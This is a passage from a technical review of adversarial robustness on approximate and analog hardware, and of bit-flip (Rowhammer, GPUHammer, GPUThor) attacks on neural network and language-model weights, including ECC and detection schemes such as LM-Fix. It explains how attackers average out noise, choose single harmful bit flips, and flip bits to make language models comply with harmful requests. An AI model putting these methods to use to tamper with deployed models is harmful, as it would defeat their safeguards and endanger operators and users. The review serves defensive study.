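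However, this way of counting favours the approximate network. The exact network's failure rate is 100% for every attack, so the count apparently includes only images that already fool it. Any disagreement between the two networks would then look like a gain for the approximate one, and images that fool only the approximate network would be left out.

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, found many such images. They put eight approximate 8-bit multipliers from the EvoApprox8b library into LeNet-5, prepared ten kinds of attack on the exact network, and measured accuracy on all the attacked images. One attack, which only reduced the images' contrast, lowered the exact network's accuracy by 0.06% and an approximate network's by 53% at a budget of 1.5. This budget is measured as the overall distance between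 two images, so it isn't comparable with the per-pixel budgets above.

The paper attributes the 53% accuracy loss to a multiplier called L40, but its detailed results appear to show that loss with another, JV3. The contrast attack lowered the JV3 network's accuracy from 93% to 45%, 53 points below the exact network's 98%. The other seven approximate networks scored between 87% and 98%, so the loss depends heavily on the circuit. PGD with a budget of 0.05 per pixel also lowered the JV3 network's accuracy by 23 points, compared with 1 point for the exact network.

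Reducing contrast is closer to testing a network in bad lighting than to a typical attack, because the direction of the change does not depend on the network. Lower contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, and if a multiplier's errors stay about the same size, they may mask those differences. This is a guess, but it would explain why one of the eight multipliers failed.

The studies also differ in their arithmetic and their attackers. Guesmi and colleagues tested one floating-point multiplier with large errors, mostly in one direction, while Siddique and Hoque tested several integer multipliers, all in networks rounded to 8 bits. Siddique and Hoque's attackers never used the approximate network. Their results therefore show that approximation doesn't always help, even against an attacker who is unaware of it, but they don't measure what an informed attacker could do. In AlexNet, approximation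 made little difference either way.

Later results are similarly mixed. In *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers*, Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues (2024) tested six multiplier configurations in three networks with FGSM, PGD and a related gradient attack. Accuracy under attack ranged from 12 percentage points higher to 30 points lower than with exact multipliers. The largest loss came from a multiplier that uses only three of the eight bits of each number. Some gains were tiny. LeNet-5 improved by 1.5625 points, which is exactly one image in 64 and suggests a test set of about that size.

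### Masked gradients

A network can resist gradient attacks either because small changes to the input don't change its answer, or because harmful changes exist but the gradient doesn't point to them. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. The standard account, summarized in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), distinguishes shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients, and inexact hardware can cause all three.

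An approximate multiplier shatters gradients because its output jumps between levels, so the slope at any one point is a poor guide to the overall trend. Read noise makes gradients stochastic because each run gives a different gradient. Gradients vanish when a network's scores are so far apart that its confidence is almost 100%, because small changes to the input hardly affect the loss.

If the function is jumpy, attackers can average the gradients at many slightly shifted copies of the input. They can also use the straight-through estimator, which hardware-aware training uses to pass gradients through the converters' rounding. If the gradients vanish, attackers can target the scores instead of the confidence.

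For random gradients, Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a method called expectation over transformation. If t is a random disturbance and f is the network's output, the method relies on the identity

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))],

where E is the average over the disturbance. The attacker samples the gradient many times at each step and follows the mean. Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. A single sample has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The mean of 100 samples has an error of only 0.3 and has the wrong sign less than once in 2,000 times. The attack takes 100 times as much computation, but the noise no longer conceals the direction.

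Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that gradient masking is often the main source of robustness in defences that add noise. They also warn that a defence can show none of the five warning signs on a popular checklist and still rely on masking, so it may fail against a better attack.

Guesmi and colleagues' multiplier is deterministic, so an attacker has no randomness to average out, but jumps in its output could make the gradients unreliable. The researchers attacked the approximate network with full access to it. Simulating the multiplier was so slow that each adversarial image took five to six days, so they used only the Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, on a small number of digits. The attacks succeeded but needed larger changes to the images than on the exact network. The peak signal-to-noise ratio,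 which falls as an image becomes more distorted, was about 4 decibels lower for Carlini–Wagner and 7.8 decibels lower for DeepFool.

These figures measure the changes that the attacks found, and smaller ones may exist. DeepFool treats the network as locally linear at each step, which works badly on a function full of jumps, so some of the 7.8 decibels may be due to DeepFool missing smaller changes. HopSkipJump needs only the network's predicted labels, so running it directly on the approximate network would have been a useful check, but the researchers ran it only on the exact and substitute networks.

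They attribute the robustness to higher confidence. In the approximate network, the top label led the runner-up by more than 0.8 in probability for 74.5% of digits, compared with less than 20% in the exact network. But confidence can rise without any change in robustness. With only two labels, scores of 2 and 1 give a lead of 0.46 in probability. Tripling both scores raises the lead to 0.91, but any change to the image that reversed their order before will still reverse it. Larger scores can also make the gradient vanish, which would hinder some attacks that rely on it.

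### Simulated crossbars

Researchers have had a similar debate about analog crossbars. In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) simulated crossbars with wire resistance and random errors of 10% in each conductance. A PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered an image network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 84 percentage points in exact software. On 64 × 64 crossbars, accuracy fell by 71 points when they prepared the attack on the exact network and by 67 when they prepared it on the crossbar version.

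The drop in accuracy is a misleading measure because it cannot exceed the accuracy before the attack. If an attack reduced a network's accuracy from 84% to zero, the drop would be 84 points. If hardware errors had already lowered the network's accuracy to 70%, the same result would be a drop of only 70 points, even though the network still got every picture wrong. The tested crossbars did reduce normal accuracy, and larger crossbars reduced it more.

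The order of the last two figures is also suspicious. In this simulation the hardware errors amount to a fixed change in the weights, so an attacker who knows the altered weights should do at least as much damage as one who does not. An informed attack that does less damage is a classic sign of gradient masking. The researchers attribute the robustness to obfuscated gradients but regard this as a genuine defence.

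Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) provide a much better test in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, because they compare attackers who are unaware of the crossbar with attackers who use it. For the informed gradient attack, they ran each picture through the simulated crossbar, recorded every layer's activations, and calculated the gradients from these as if the arithmetic were exact. The table gives accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures for their least exact crossbar, which lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures from 92.4% to 88.3%.

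| Attack | Exact hardware | Crossbar, unaware attacker | Crossbar, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD through substitute networks, budget 4/255 | 18.9% | 30.4% | 1.3% |
| PGD with known weights, budget 1/255 | 19.6% | 55.0% | 28.8% |
| PGD with known weights, budget 2/255 | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.9% |

The benefit became a disadvantage against attacks through substitute networks once the attacker trained the substitutes on the crossbar's outputs. Most of the benefit against gradient attacks with known weights disappeared. On ImageNet, the gain fell from 9.9 points against an unaware attacker to 0.4 against an informed one. The remaining gains are upper limits because the informed attacker still calculated gradients with ideal arithmetic, and a more accurate method might reduce them further.

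The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, gave a similar result. An attacker unaware of the crossbar reduced accuracy to 9.3% on the exact network but only to 71.2% on the crossbar. In a separate test on a different crossbar, with a budget of 8/255 and only 30 queries, an attacker who queried the crossbar directly reduced its accuracy to 66.6%, slightly below the exact network's 67.5%. The crossbar's errors protected the network from images prepared elsewhere, but not from a search on the crossbar itself.

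An attacker who models the hardware incorrectly may do worse than one who doesn't model it at all. Roy and colleagues prepared attacks on their least exact crossbar and used them against their most exact one, where the network's accuracy was 43.5%. Attacks that assumed exact arithmetic reduced it to 17.6%. Keeping a chip's details secret would therefore make some attacks harder until those details became known.

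Much simpler measures can work as well against an unaware attacker. Rounding the pixels to 4 bits on exact hardware scored 55.3% in the test where the crossbar scored 55.0%, and its normal accuracy was 1.5 points higher. The effect of rounding inside the network is less clear. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), some studies find that robustness rises and falls irregularly with the number of bits, while others find that moderate rounding helps.

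### Attacks on a real phase-change chip

The most realistic evidence comes from Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025. They ran a nine-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10 on IBM's 64-core chip and attacked it with PGD, Square and OnePixel. They compared five targets:

| Target | Accuracy without attack | Where they prepared the attack |
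|---|---|---|
| Original network in floating point | 88.42% | On the target |
| The same after hardware-aware training | 87.80% | On the target |
| Simulated digital chip, 4-bit weights | 86.56% | On the target |
| Simulation of the analog chip | 84.85% | On the target |
| Analog chip | 84.31% | On the simulation |

All three attacks were less successful after hardware-aware training, less successful still on the digital chip, and least successful on the analog chip. The simulation closely matched the chip.

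Lammie and colleagues avoided the problem with the drop in accuracy by counting only pictures that the target classified correctly before the attack. This still distorts the success rate slightly, because the pictures excluded due to hardware noise are probably the easiest to attack. The analog chip's accuracy was 4.1 percentage points lower than the original network's, so excluding these pictures could lower the success rate by about 5 points at most.

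To find the source of the robustness, the researchers simulated one kind of noise at a time and adjusted each until it lowered accuracy by 5%. Noise added to a column's output protected the network better than noise in the weights. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while the effect of output noise does not. The attacks' success depended heavily on the amount of noise, but not on whether the noise changed on every use or stayed fixed. With weight noise alone, matching the chip's robustness required enough noise to lower accuracy by about 5%, and noise that lowered it by only 1% gave much less protection.

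Fixed noise works as well as fresh noise, which is puzzling. An attacker who knows the exact fixed errors faces an ordinary network with slightly different weights, and there is no general reason why random changes to the weights should make a network hard to fool. The attacks may not have fully used the fixed errors, or larger errors may disrupt the search for adversarial inputs in some other way.

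The researchers then gave the attacker access to the chip. For PGD, they sent 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and calculated the weights that best fit the outputs, which revealed most of the programming noise. At each step of the attack, they ran the image on the chip, recorded the inputs to every layer, and calculated the gradient in software from the recorded values and the estimated weights. They also ran OnePixel using the chip's outputs. Because these attacks are slow and the cells drift while they run, the researchers used only 1,000 images.

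Both attacks succeeded more often than attacks prepared on the simulation, but less often than attacks on the digital chip, so some protection remained even against an attacker who had the hardware. Attacking the chip was also laborious, since somebody outside the laboratory would have to probe the signals inside it. The researchers point out that the resulting images are tailored to that one chip, so they are of limited use against thousands of others.

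The published method does not mention repeating each step and averaging the gradients, although this technique, called expectation over transformation, removes disturbances like read noise. Estimating the weights from many inputs deals with the chip's fixed errors, but the read noise still changes each time an image passes through the chip. OnePixel uses no gradients, so it is a check on gradient masking, but its search compares noisy scores and sometimes keeps a change that did no damage. Repeating each query would reduce these mistakes.

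The table compares the strongest attackers in the five main studies. "Not needed" means the simulated errors were fixed, so there was no noise to average out.

| Study | Strongest attacker | Gradient-free attack on the inexact hardware | Averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues | Full access, few pictures | No | Not needed |
| Siddique and Hoque | Exact copy only | No | Not needed |
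| Bhattacharjee and Panda | Altered weights | No | Not needed |
| Roy and colleagues | Simulated crossbar | Yes, 30 queries | Not needed |
| Lammie and colleagues | Real chip | Yes, OnePixel | None described |

There is good evidence that inexact hardware often defeats attacks prepared on a copy of the model that runs on exact hardware, at least for small image classifiers. The evidence that it protects against attackers who can use the inexact hardware itself is weak. The one study that tested such attackers thoroughly in simulation found that most of the benefit vanished, and the one that tested a chip left out the standard method for dealing with noise. A company that sells a device to the public should probably assume that some attackers will buy one.

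The protection may also be temporary. Lammie and colleagues expect it to weaken as manufacturers improve memory cells and noise suppression. In their simulations, drift lowered accuracy from 87.1% to 80.9% in a week while robustness tended to rise, which again links the protection to errors that engineers are trying to remove. They suggest that designers could add noise deliberately, preferably at the column outputs. This would reduce accuracy, so designers would have to compare it with other defences.

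### Hardware-aware training as a defence

Some of the protection comes from training and would remain on perfect hardware. In the chip study, hardware-aware training made attacks succeed less often even when the network ran in floating point, where no noise could hide the gradients. The training lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, likewise found that such training made memristor networks significantly more robust, even with limited knowledge of the errors that would occur in use.

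Training a network to tolerate simulated hardware errors could plausibly also give it some protection against adversarial inputs. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x. Changing the weights by d shifts this sum by d·x, and changing the input by δ shifts it by w·δ. Training that makes later layers insensitive to the first shift should also help with the second. But the simulated errors are random, while the attacker's change is a worst-case error, which can do far more harm than a random error of the same size.

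Adversarial training prepares a network for the worst case by training it on adversarial inputs. It takes much more computation than ordinary training and does not combine easily with analog hardware. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) reports that these networks tolerate noise less well than ordinary ones and lose more accuracy on simulated crossbars. The crossbar's errors made them more robust only when the attack budget was large enough. A designer who wants protection from both noise and attackers would therefore have to train for both and test the result on the intended hardware.

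### Larger models

Few tests have used larger networks, and nearly all of those were simulations. Lammie and colleagues simulated their chip running an image network that distinguishes 10,000 species of plants and animals. Accuracy fell from 60.1% to 57.7%, and the simulated chip again resisted all three attacks best. They also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Analog noise lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 82.0% and made a gradient-based text attack less successful. The attack is meant to replace words without changing the meaning, but several of the published examples are so garbled that a reader would notice at once.

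More recent work extends the idea to other networks and hardware. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) describes adding random noise in software after the first block of a vision transformer. Moderate noise made the network more robust to PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased. In *The Unlikely Hero*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that the errors of photonic chips can also serve as a built-in defence.

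There seem to be no published tests of adversarial inputs to current large language models on analog or approximate hardware. The results for image classifiers may not carry over, because an attacker often wants a language model to comply with a harmful request, and noise can make it more likely to comply even without an attack. In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, for example, noise alone made the original Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful requests. An attacker would start with that advantage on a noisy chip, and could resend any request the model refused.

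## Deliberate faults in weights and memory

An attacker can also change the network itself instead of its inputs. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes a few chosen bits of a stored model while a chip is running it. Networks that keep their accuracy through hundreds of thousands of random bit errors can fail completely after one chosen flip. Researchers have used an ordinary program to flip bits in the memory of several graphics processors (GPUs), and on one of them they also defeated the error-correcting memory meant to prevent the damage.

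### Why one flip can be enough

Most random bit errors do little harm because they hit an unimportant bit, an unimportant weight, or both. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip will target important bits in important weights.

If a neuron adds 1,000 products with random signs, weights of about 0.01 and activations of about 1, the total is typically about 0.3. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one FP16 weight multiplies that weight by 65,536, so its product becomes about 655. The neuron's output then depends almost entirely on one input. Summing many products doesn't average out the error, because the error is about 2,000 times as large as the correct sum.

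Fixed-point formats and weight clipping, which helped networks tolerate errors in low-voltage memory, limit how far a bit flip can move a weight, but some weights still matter more than others. A flip that turns a weight of 0.05 into −0.05 changes the sum by 0.1 if the activation the weight multiplies is 1, and by 100 if the activation is 1,000. The outlier activations of language models are partly predictable, so anyone with a copy of the model can look for the weights that multiply them, and anyone can get a copy of an openly released model.

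### Rowhammer and low voltage

DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Each time the memory opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. A Rowhammer attack opens rows so often that a nearby cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, and its bit flips. The attacker's program changes the data without accessing it, and only needs to use the same memory chip, as the programs of different customers may do on a rented GPU.

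Rowhammer has become easier as memory cells have shrunk. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have bypassed these circuits in several generations of memory.

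An attacker who controls a chip's power supply, or the software that sets its voltage, can also cause faults by lowering the voltage. The weakest memory cells fail first, as they do when a designer lowers the voltage to save energy. Logic can fail too, because transistors switch more slowly at low voltage and a result may not be ready when the next step needs it. These errors can be large because the upper bits of a sum depend on carries from the lower bits and often settle last.

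An attacker who lowers the voltage can control when faults occur and roughly how many, but has little control over which weights they hit. Training for random bit errors should therefore protect better against this attack than against a flip aimed at one weight. The protection would be weaker against an attacker who has mapped the chip's weak cells, because the locations of those cells don't change.

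### Image networks and GPUHammer

Bit-flip attacks on neural networks began in simulation. Lin and colleagues describe a 2019 study, *Terminal Brain Damage*, in which changing the highest exponent bit of a single weight from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by up to 99%. Almost half of the weights were vulnerable to this kind of attack. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) recount in *SBFA* that other attacks from the same period searched for the most harmful combination of flips, and that as few as three could be enough. Later versions made a network give a chosen wrong answer to particular inputs.

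GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics cards. With ECC switched off, eight bits flipped in the four memory banks they tested. They used four of these flips to attack five image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each flip, they placed the network at 50 random positions in memory, so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and recorded the worst result. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for two of the flips. The flip in the last column changes a weight by at most about 6%.

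| Network | No flip | Highest exponent bit flipped | Middle fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

One flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to about 0.1%, as expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. These results are the worst of 50 attempts, but such damage was common. With the exponent flip in the table, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the five networks' accuracy on average. The attack had to hit the right bit of a weight, but which weight hardly mattered.

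Whether the available flips were useful also depended on the number format. None of the flips on the tested card lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the same attack did little to networks in that format. Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find a flip that lines up with that bit.

### Single flips in language models

Guo and colleagues tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in bfloat16 and 8-bit integers. They flipped bits in software and allowed only flips that kept a weight within its layer's normal range. This excludes jumps such as the one from 0.01 to 655. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test. Each bfloat16 result came from a single bit flip.

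| Model | bfloat16, before | bfloat16, after | 8-bit, before | 8-bit, after | Flips in 8-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 0% | 48% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% | 63% | 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 0% | 67% | 5% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0% | 69% | 0% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 0% | 64% | 4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 0% | 79% | 8% | 1 |

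Guessing would score 25%, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. On a second test, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, one flip again defeated every bfloat16 model. Across both tests, one flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases with 8-bit weights. Gemma was the most resistant and still scored 43% on the film reviews after seven flips.

The 8-bit versions keep some small lists, such as biases and normalization factors, in 16-bit floating point. When Guo and colleagues could attack these as well, one bit flip was enough in every case. A normalization factor is a natural weak point because it scales a whole channel for every token. Protecting these lists would take very little memory, but it would not stop the 11 attacks that succeeded on 8-bit weights alone.

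In Qwen3-1.7B, Guo and colleagues found 53 bits that, when flipped individually, could each push the MMLU score below the level of random guessing. The model has about 27 billion weight bits, so a random flip has about a 1 in 500 million chance of hitting one of the 53. Their search tested only the most promising candidates and probably missed many others. But even if there were 10,000 times as many, the chance would be only about 1 in 50,000. A manufacturer could therefore test a model with thousands of random flips without finding any of these bits.

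The scores come from 100 questions and are the lowest of three runs, which matters little for a fall from 70% to zero. A more important limitation is that Guo and colleagues changed the bits directly, whereas a real attacker also needs a memory cell that flips in the right place.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report similar results for Qwen and DeepSeek models in .gguf, a common file format for running models on personal computers. Average accuracy was 5.2% after one group of chosen bit flips and 57.3% after random ones. They also report flips that made a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. This is weaker evidence because they don't make clear how many bits they flipped in each trial.

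An attacker may prefer to leave the model working, because users would notice if its accuracy fell to zero. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites two attacks in which 5 to 25 bit flips made language models comply with harmful requests. Users who ask ordinary questions might not notice such a change.

### How error-correcting memory works

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits so that valid patterns differ from each other in several places. A simple code stores each bit four times, as 0000 or 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result is 0001, which is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory restores 0000. If two bits flip, the result is 0011, which is equally close to both, so the memory detects the error but cannot correct it. If three bits flip, the result is 0111, which the memory changes to 1111, adding a fourth wrong bit and hiding the error.

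Real memory uses codes that take less extra space but have the same three outcomes. Nvidia doesn't publish the code of the A6000, but tests suggest that the card adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, which takes 6.25% of the memory. This inferred layout must be incomplete, since detecting every pair of flips in 128 data bits takes nine check bits and one byte holds only eight.

All the flips in GPUHammer were single-bit errors, so ECC would have corrected them. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed inference on the A6000 by 3 to 10%, depending on the network. ECC is off by default on these cards, and Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by recommending that owners turn it on.

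### GPUThor

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a much stronger attack from the same laboratory, caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. On the A6000, about one bit in 75,000 could now flip, instead of one in 540 million, so an attacker who needs a flip in a particular place has a far better chance of finding one.

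They then counted how often several flips fell within the same 16 bytes, where ECC could not repair them. These counts come from four memory banks on each card. The fourth column gives the number of double errors expected if the flips landed at random, which is about n²/2N for n flips among N blocks of 16 bytes.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double-bit errors found | Expected by chance | Triple-bit errors found |
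|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 73,000 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,000 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| A5000 | 378,000 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,000 | 53 | 49 | 0 |
| All four | – | 387 | 335 | 2 |

The attack produced 387 double-bit and 2 triple-bit errors, and chance explains most of the double-bit ones. Because the number of chance double-bit errors grows with the square of the flip rate, ECC can quickly become inadequate as the rate rises. At GPUHammer's flip rate, chance would produce one double-bit error in about 500,000 gigabytes.

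Lin and colleagues could switch ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. With ECC on, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, about one per hour, and one that ECC changed into different wrong data without reporting an error. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If a cloud provider takes 18 minutes to restore a machine, an attacker could keep it out of service 23% of the time.

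The researchers also took full control of the host computer with ECC on. After a GPU detects a double error, it keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, while programs can still use the corrupted data. That was long enough for the attack to work on computers without an active IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. An attack using the silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. Preparation took four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

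This attack targeted the table that records which program may use which memory, not a network's weights. But an attacker who can write anywhere in memory can replace any weight directly. ECC would not detect the change, because the memory calculates new check bits for whatever a program writes.

Nvidia's new security notice, issued in August 2026, advises owners to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch error counts and restrict untrusted programs, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Lin and colleagues counted the 387 double errors with ECC off, but the article describes them as results with ECC on.

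The attack caused no flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, the RTX 4090 with GDDR6X memory, and the A30 with HBM2, a type of high-bandwidth memory. Lin and colleagues did not test it on A100, H100 or Blackwell data-centre chips, or on HBM3 or GDDR7 memory. GPUHammer had caused no flips on an A100, but it was a much weaker attack. On the GPUHammer website, Lin and colleagues describe the H100 and the RTX 5090 as unaffected because their memory chips contain their own ECC, but they report no tests. The GPUThor paper warns that several flips together could defeat this ECC too. The risk to the data-centre chips that run many of the largest language models is therefore unknown.

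### Whether approximation uses up the margin for faults

Approximate hardware already makes errors, so a smaller fault may be enough to change the network's answer. In *Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators*, Siddique, Basu and Hoque simulated permanent faults, in which one bit of a circuit always stays at 0 or always at 1. In networks that recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, such a fault reduced accuracy by up to 66% with approximate multipliers, while the same faulty bit reduced it by only 9% with exact ones.

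This is plausibly because a permanent fault can push many products in the same direction, so it adds directly to any bias in the multiplier. But the 66% is the most extreme case, so the usual difference may be much smaller.

Some approximate circuits make faults less harmful. In *Approximate Fault-Tolerant Neural Network Systems*, Traiola, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024) simulated temporary single-bit flips in LeNet-5's weights as they entered an accelerator's MAC units. They called a flip critical if it changed the network's answer or lowered its confidence by more than 5%.

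| Multiplier | Energy saving | Accuracy without faults | Critical flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 16-bit | – | 99.07% | 23.2% |
| Exact 8-bit | 50% | 99.05% | 12.3% |
| Approximate 2PT | 50.3% | 99.08% | 12.3% |
| Approximate 2QH | 51.2% | 99.10% | 16.2% |
| Approximate 2R5 | 52% | 99.06% | 17.3% |
| Approximate 34P | 55% | 98.24% | 2.8% |
| Approximate 2TE | 55.6% | 9.8% | 68.8% |

The 34P multiplier had less than a quarter as many critical flips as the exact 8-bit multiplier, but was 0.8 points less accurate. It left the network's output unchanged after 74% of flips, perhaps because it discards much of the information that a flip disturbs. Three of the five approximate multipliers had more critical flips than the exact 8-bit one. Two of these, 2QH and 2R5, had 32% and 41% more, but were just as accurate as the exact one when there were no faults, so an ordinary accuracy test would not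 reveal the difference.

The improvement from 16 to 8 bits is puzzling. The lower half of a 16-bit weight contributes very little to its value, so flips there should rarely matter, and the 16-bit network should have the smaller share of critical flips. Traiola and colleagues do not explain it. Their results and those of Siddique and colleagues concern different kinds of fault, so both can be right. Whether approximation uses up the margin depends on the circuit, so a designer has to test each circuit by injecting faults.

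Approximation can also save enough energy to offset what protection uses. The traditional method runs three copies of a circuit and takes a majority vote. The lowest-power 8-bit approximate multiplier that Meng and colleagues measured uses 4.6 microwatts, so three copies would use 13.8, well below the 22.9 of a single exact multiplier. But that design lost almost 7 points of accuracy even after retraining. Three copies of their best 7-bit design would use 23.7 microwatts, compared with 15.7 for one exact 7-bit multiplier. Tripling therefore saves energy overall only if approximation cuts each multiplier's energy by more than two-thirds.

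Lower-overhead schemes protect only part of the computation. Traiola and colleagues describe one that duplicates selected operations and checks them imprecisely. They also describe AdAM, an approximate multiplier that uses idle parts of its adder to detect faults and sets the faulty bits to zero.

None of these circuits helps against a flipped bit in a stored weight, because every copy would read the same wrong number. Shorter number formats are more useful here because they free memory for ECC. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights halves the memory they occupy, and ECC takes about 6%, so a designer can add it and still keep most of the saving.

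### Range checks, detection and repair

For low-voltage DRAM, Koppula and colleagues used a range check that replaces implausibly large values with zero. The same check should stop most of the damage from GPUHammer's exponent flips. It would miss the flips that Guo and colleagues chose, because these keep every weight within the normal range of its layer. A limit on activations might catch some of them, but it would have to be loose because language models produce huge activations in normal use.

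LM-Fix, the system from Tahmasivand and colleagues, looks for damage in the model's behaviour instead. It regularly runs a fixed test text through the model and compares the output with a stored copy. Any difference means that something has changed. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested ten language models with 500,000 random single flips each:

| Length of test text | Flips detected | Extra running time |
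|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

Longer texts work better because they exercise more of the model. The bit flips that LM-Fix missed were mostly in the lowest bits of a weight and made no meaningful difference to the model's predictions. LM-Fix also detected every tested variant of the two attacks that make models comply with harmful requests.

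LM-Fix can then repair the damage without reloading the model. It stores the results of multiplying some test inputs by the undamaged weights, which takes 1.9 to 5% extra memory. Suppose a neuron has the weights 3 and 5, and the test inputs are 2 and 3. The stored result is 2 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 21. If a bit flip turns the 5 into 69, the result becomes 213. Comparing the outputs shows which neuron is affected, and a second test with the weight matrix rotated shows which of its weights is wrong. LM-Fix then solves 2 × 3 + 3w = 21 and recovers w = 5. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer this way, over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

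The tests did not include an attacker who knows the test text and looks for flips that leave the model's output on it unchanged. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that the checks can be infrequent, because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per memory bank to find a useful flip. GPUThor needed less than a minute, and its whole attack took about a minute with ECC off. Checking after every response is therefore much safer, but even this may fail if the attacker has taken over the host computer and can change the stored copy.

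The comparison also requires hardware that produces exactly the same output each time. An approximate digital chip can do so if the stored copy comes from the same design. On an analog chip, read noise would make almost every comparison fail.

Operators can also watch how many errors ECC corrects, since a sudden rise may be a sign of Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so a low count does not rule out an attack.

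### Photonic chips

Lu and colleagues tested their built-in photonic defence against bit-flip attacks on stored weights. The defence stores some weights in unary code, in which the number 5 is five 1s among 255 bits. Any single flip then changes a weight by only one step, whereas flipping the top bit of an 8-bit binary weight changes it by 128. Storing every weight in unary code would take about 32 times as much memory, so Lu and colleagues use it only for the most sensitive weights and shorten it for small values.

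For the remaining weights, the chip keeps a small checksum for each group. If a checksum no longer matches, the chip replaces the whole group with a typical value chosen in advance. With 2% extra memory, an image classifier scored 83 to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with 25 to 80% for earlier defences.

These results support the coding and repair scheme, but they are not evidence that photonic noise protects against attacks. The scheme builds on rounding and the removal of unneeded weights, both common on digital chips. Unary code suits the converters in photonic hardware, but a digital chip could store its sensitive weights in unary code too. The noise cannot restore a flipped bit and only adds a small error to a weight that is already wrong.

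## Telling tampering from ordinary error

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it on trusted hardware and compare every bit. Exact comparison works well for data that a chip only stores. An operator can record a cryptographic hash of a model's weights (a short fingerprint of the file), and a single flipped bit will change the hash. But even untampered hardware often produces slightly different results for the same computation, so exact comparison is a poor test of computed results.

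An analog chip's results differ from run to run because of read noise. An ordinary GPU's results can differ too, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. If each step is rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order depends on the GPU's design, its software and how busy it is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different texts. A checker therefore has to accept a range of results, and an attacker can make any change that keeps the results within that range.

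### What a tolerance lets through

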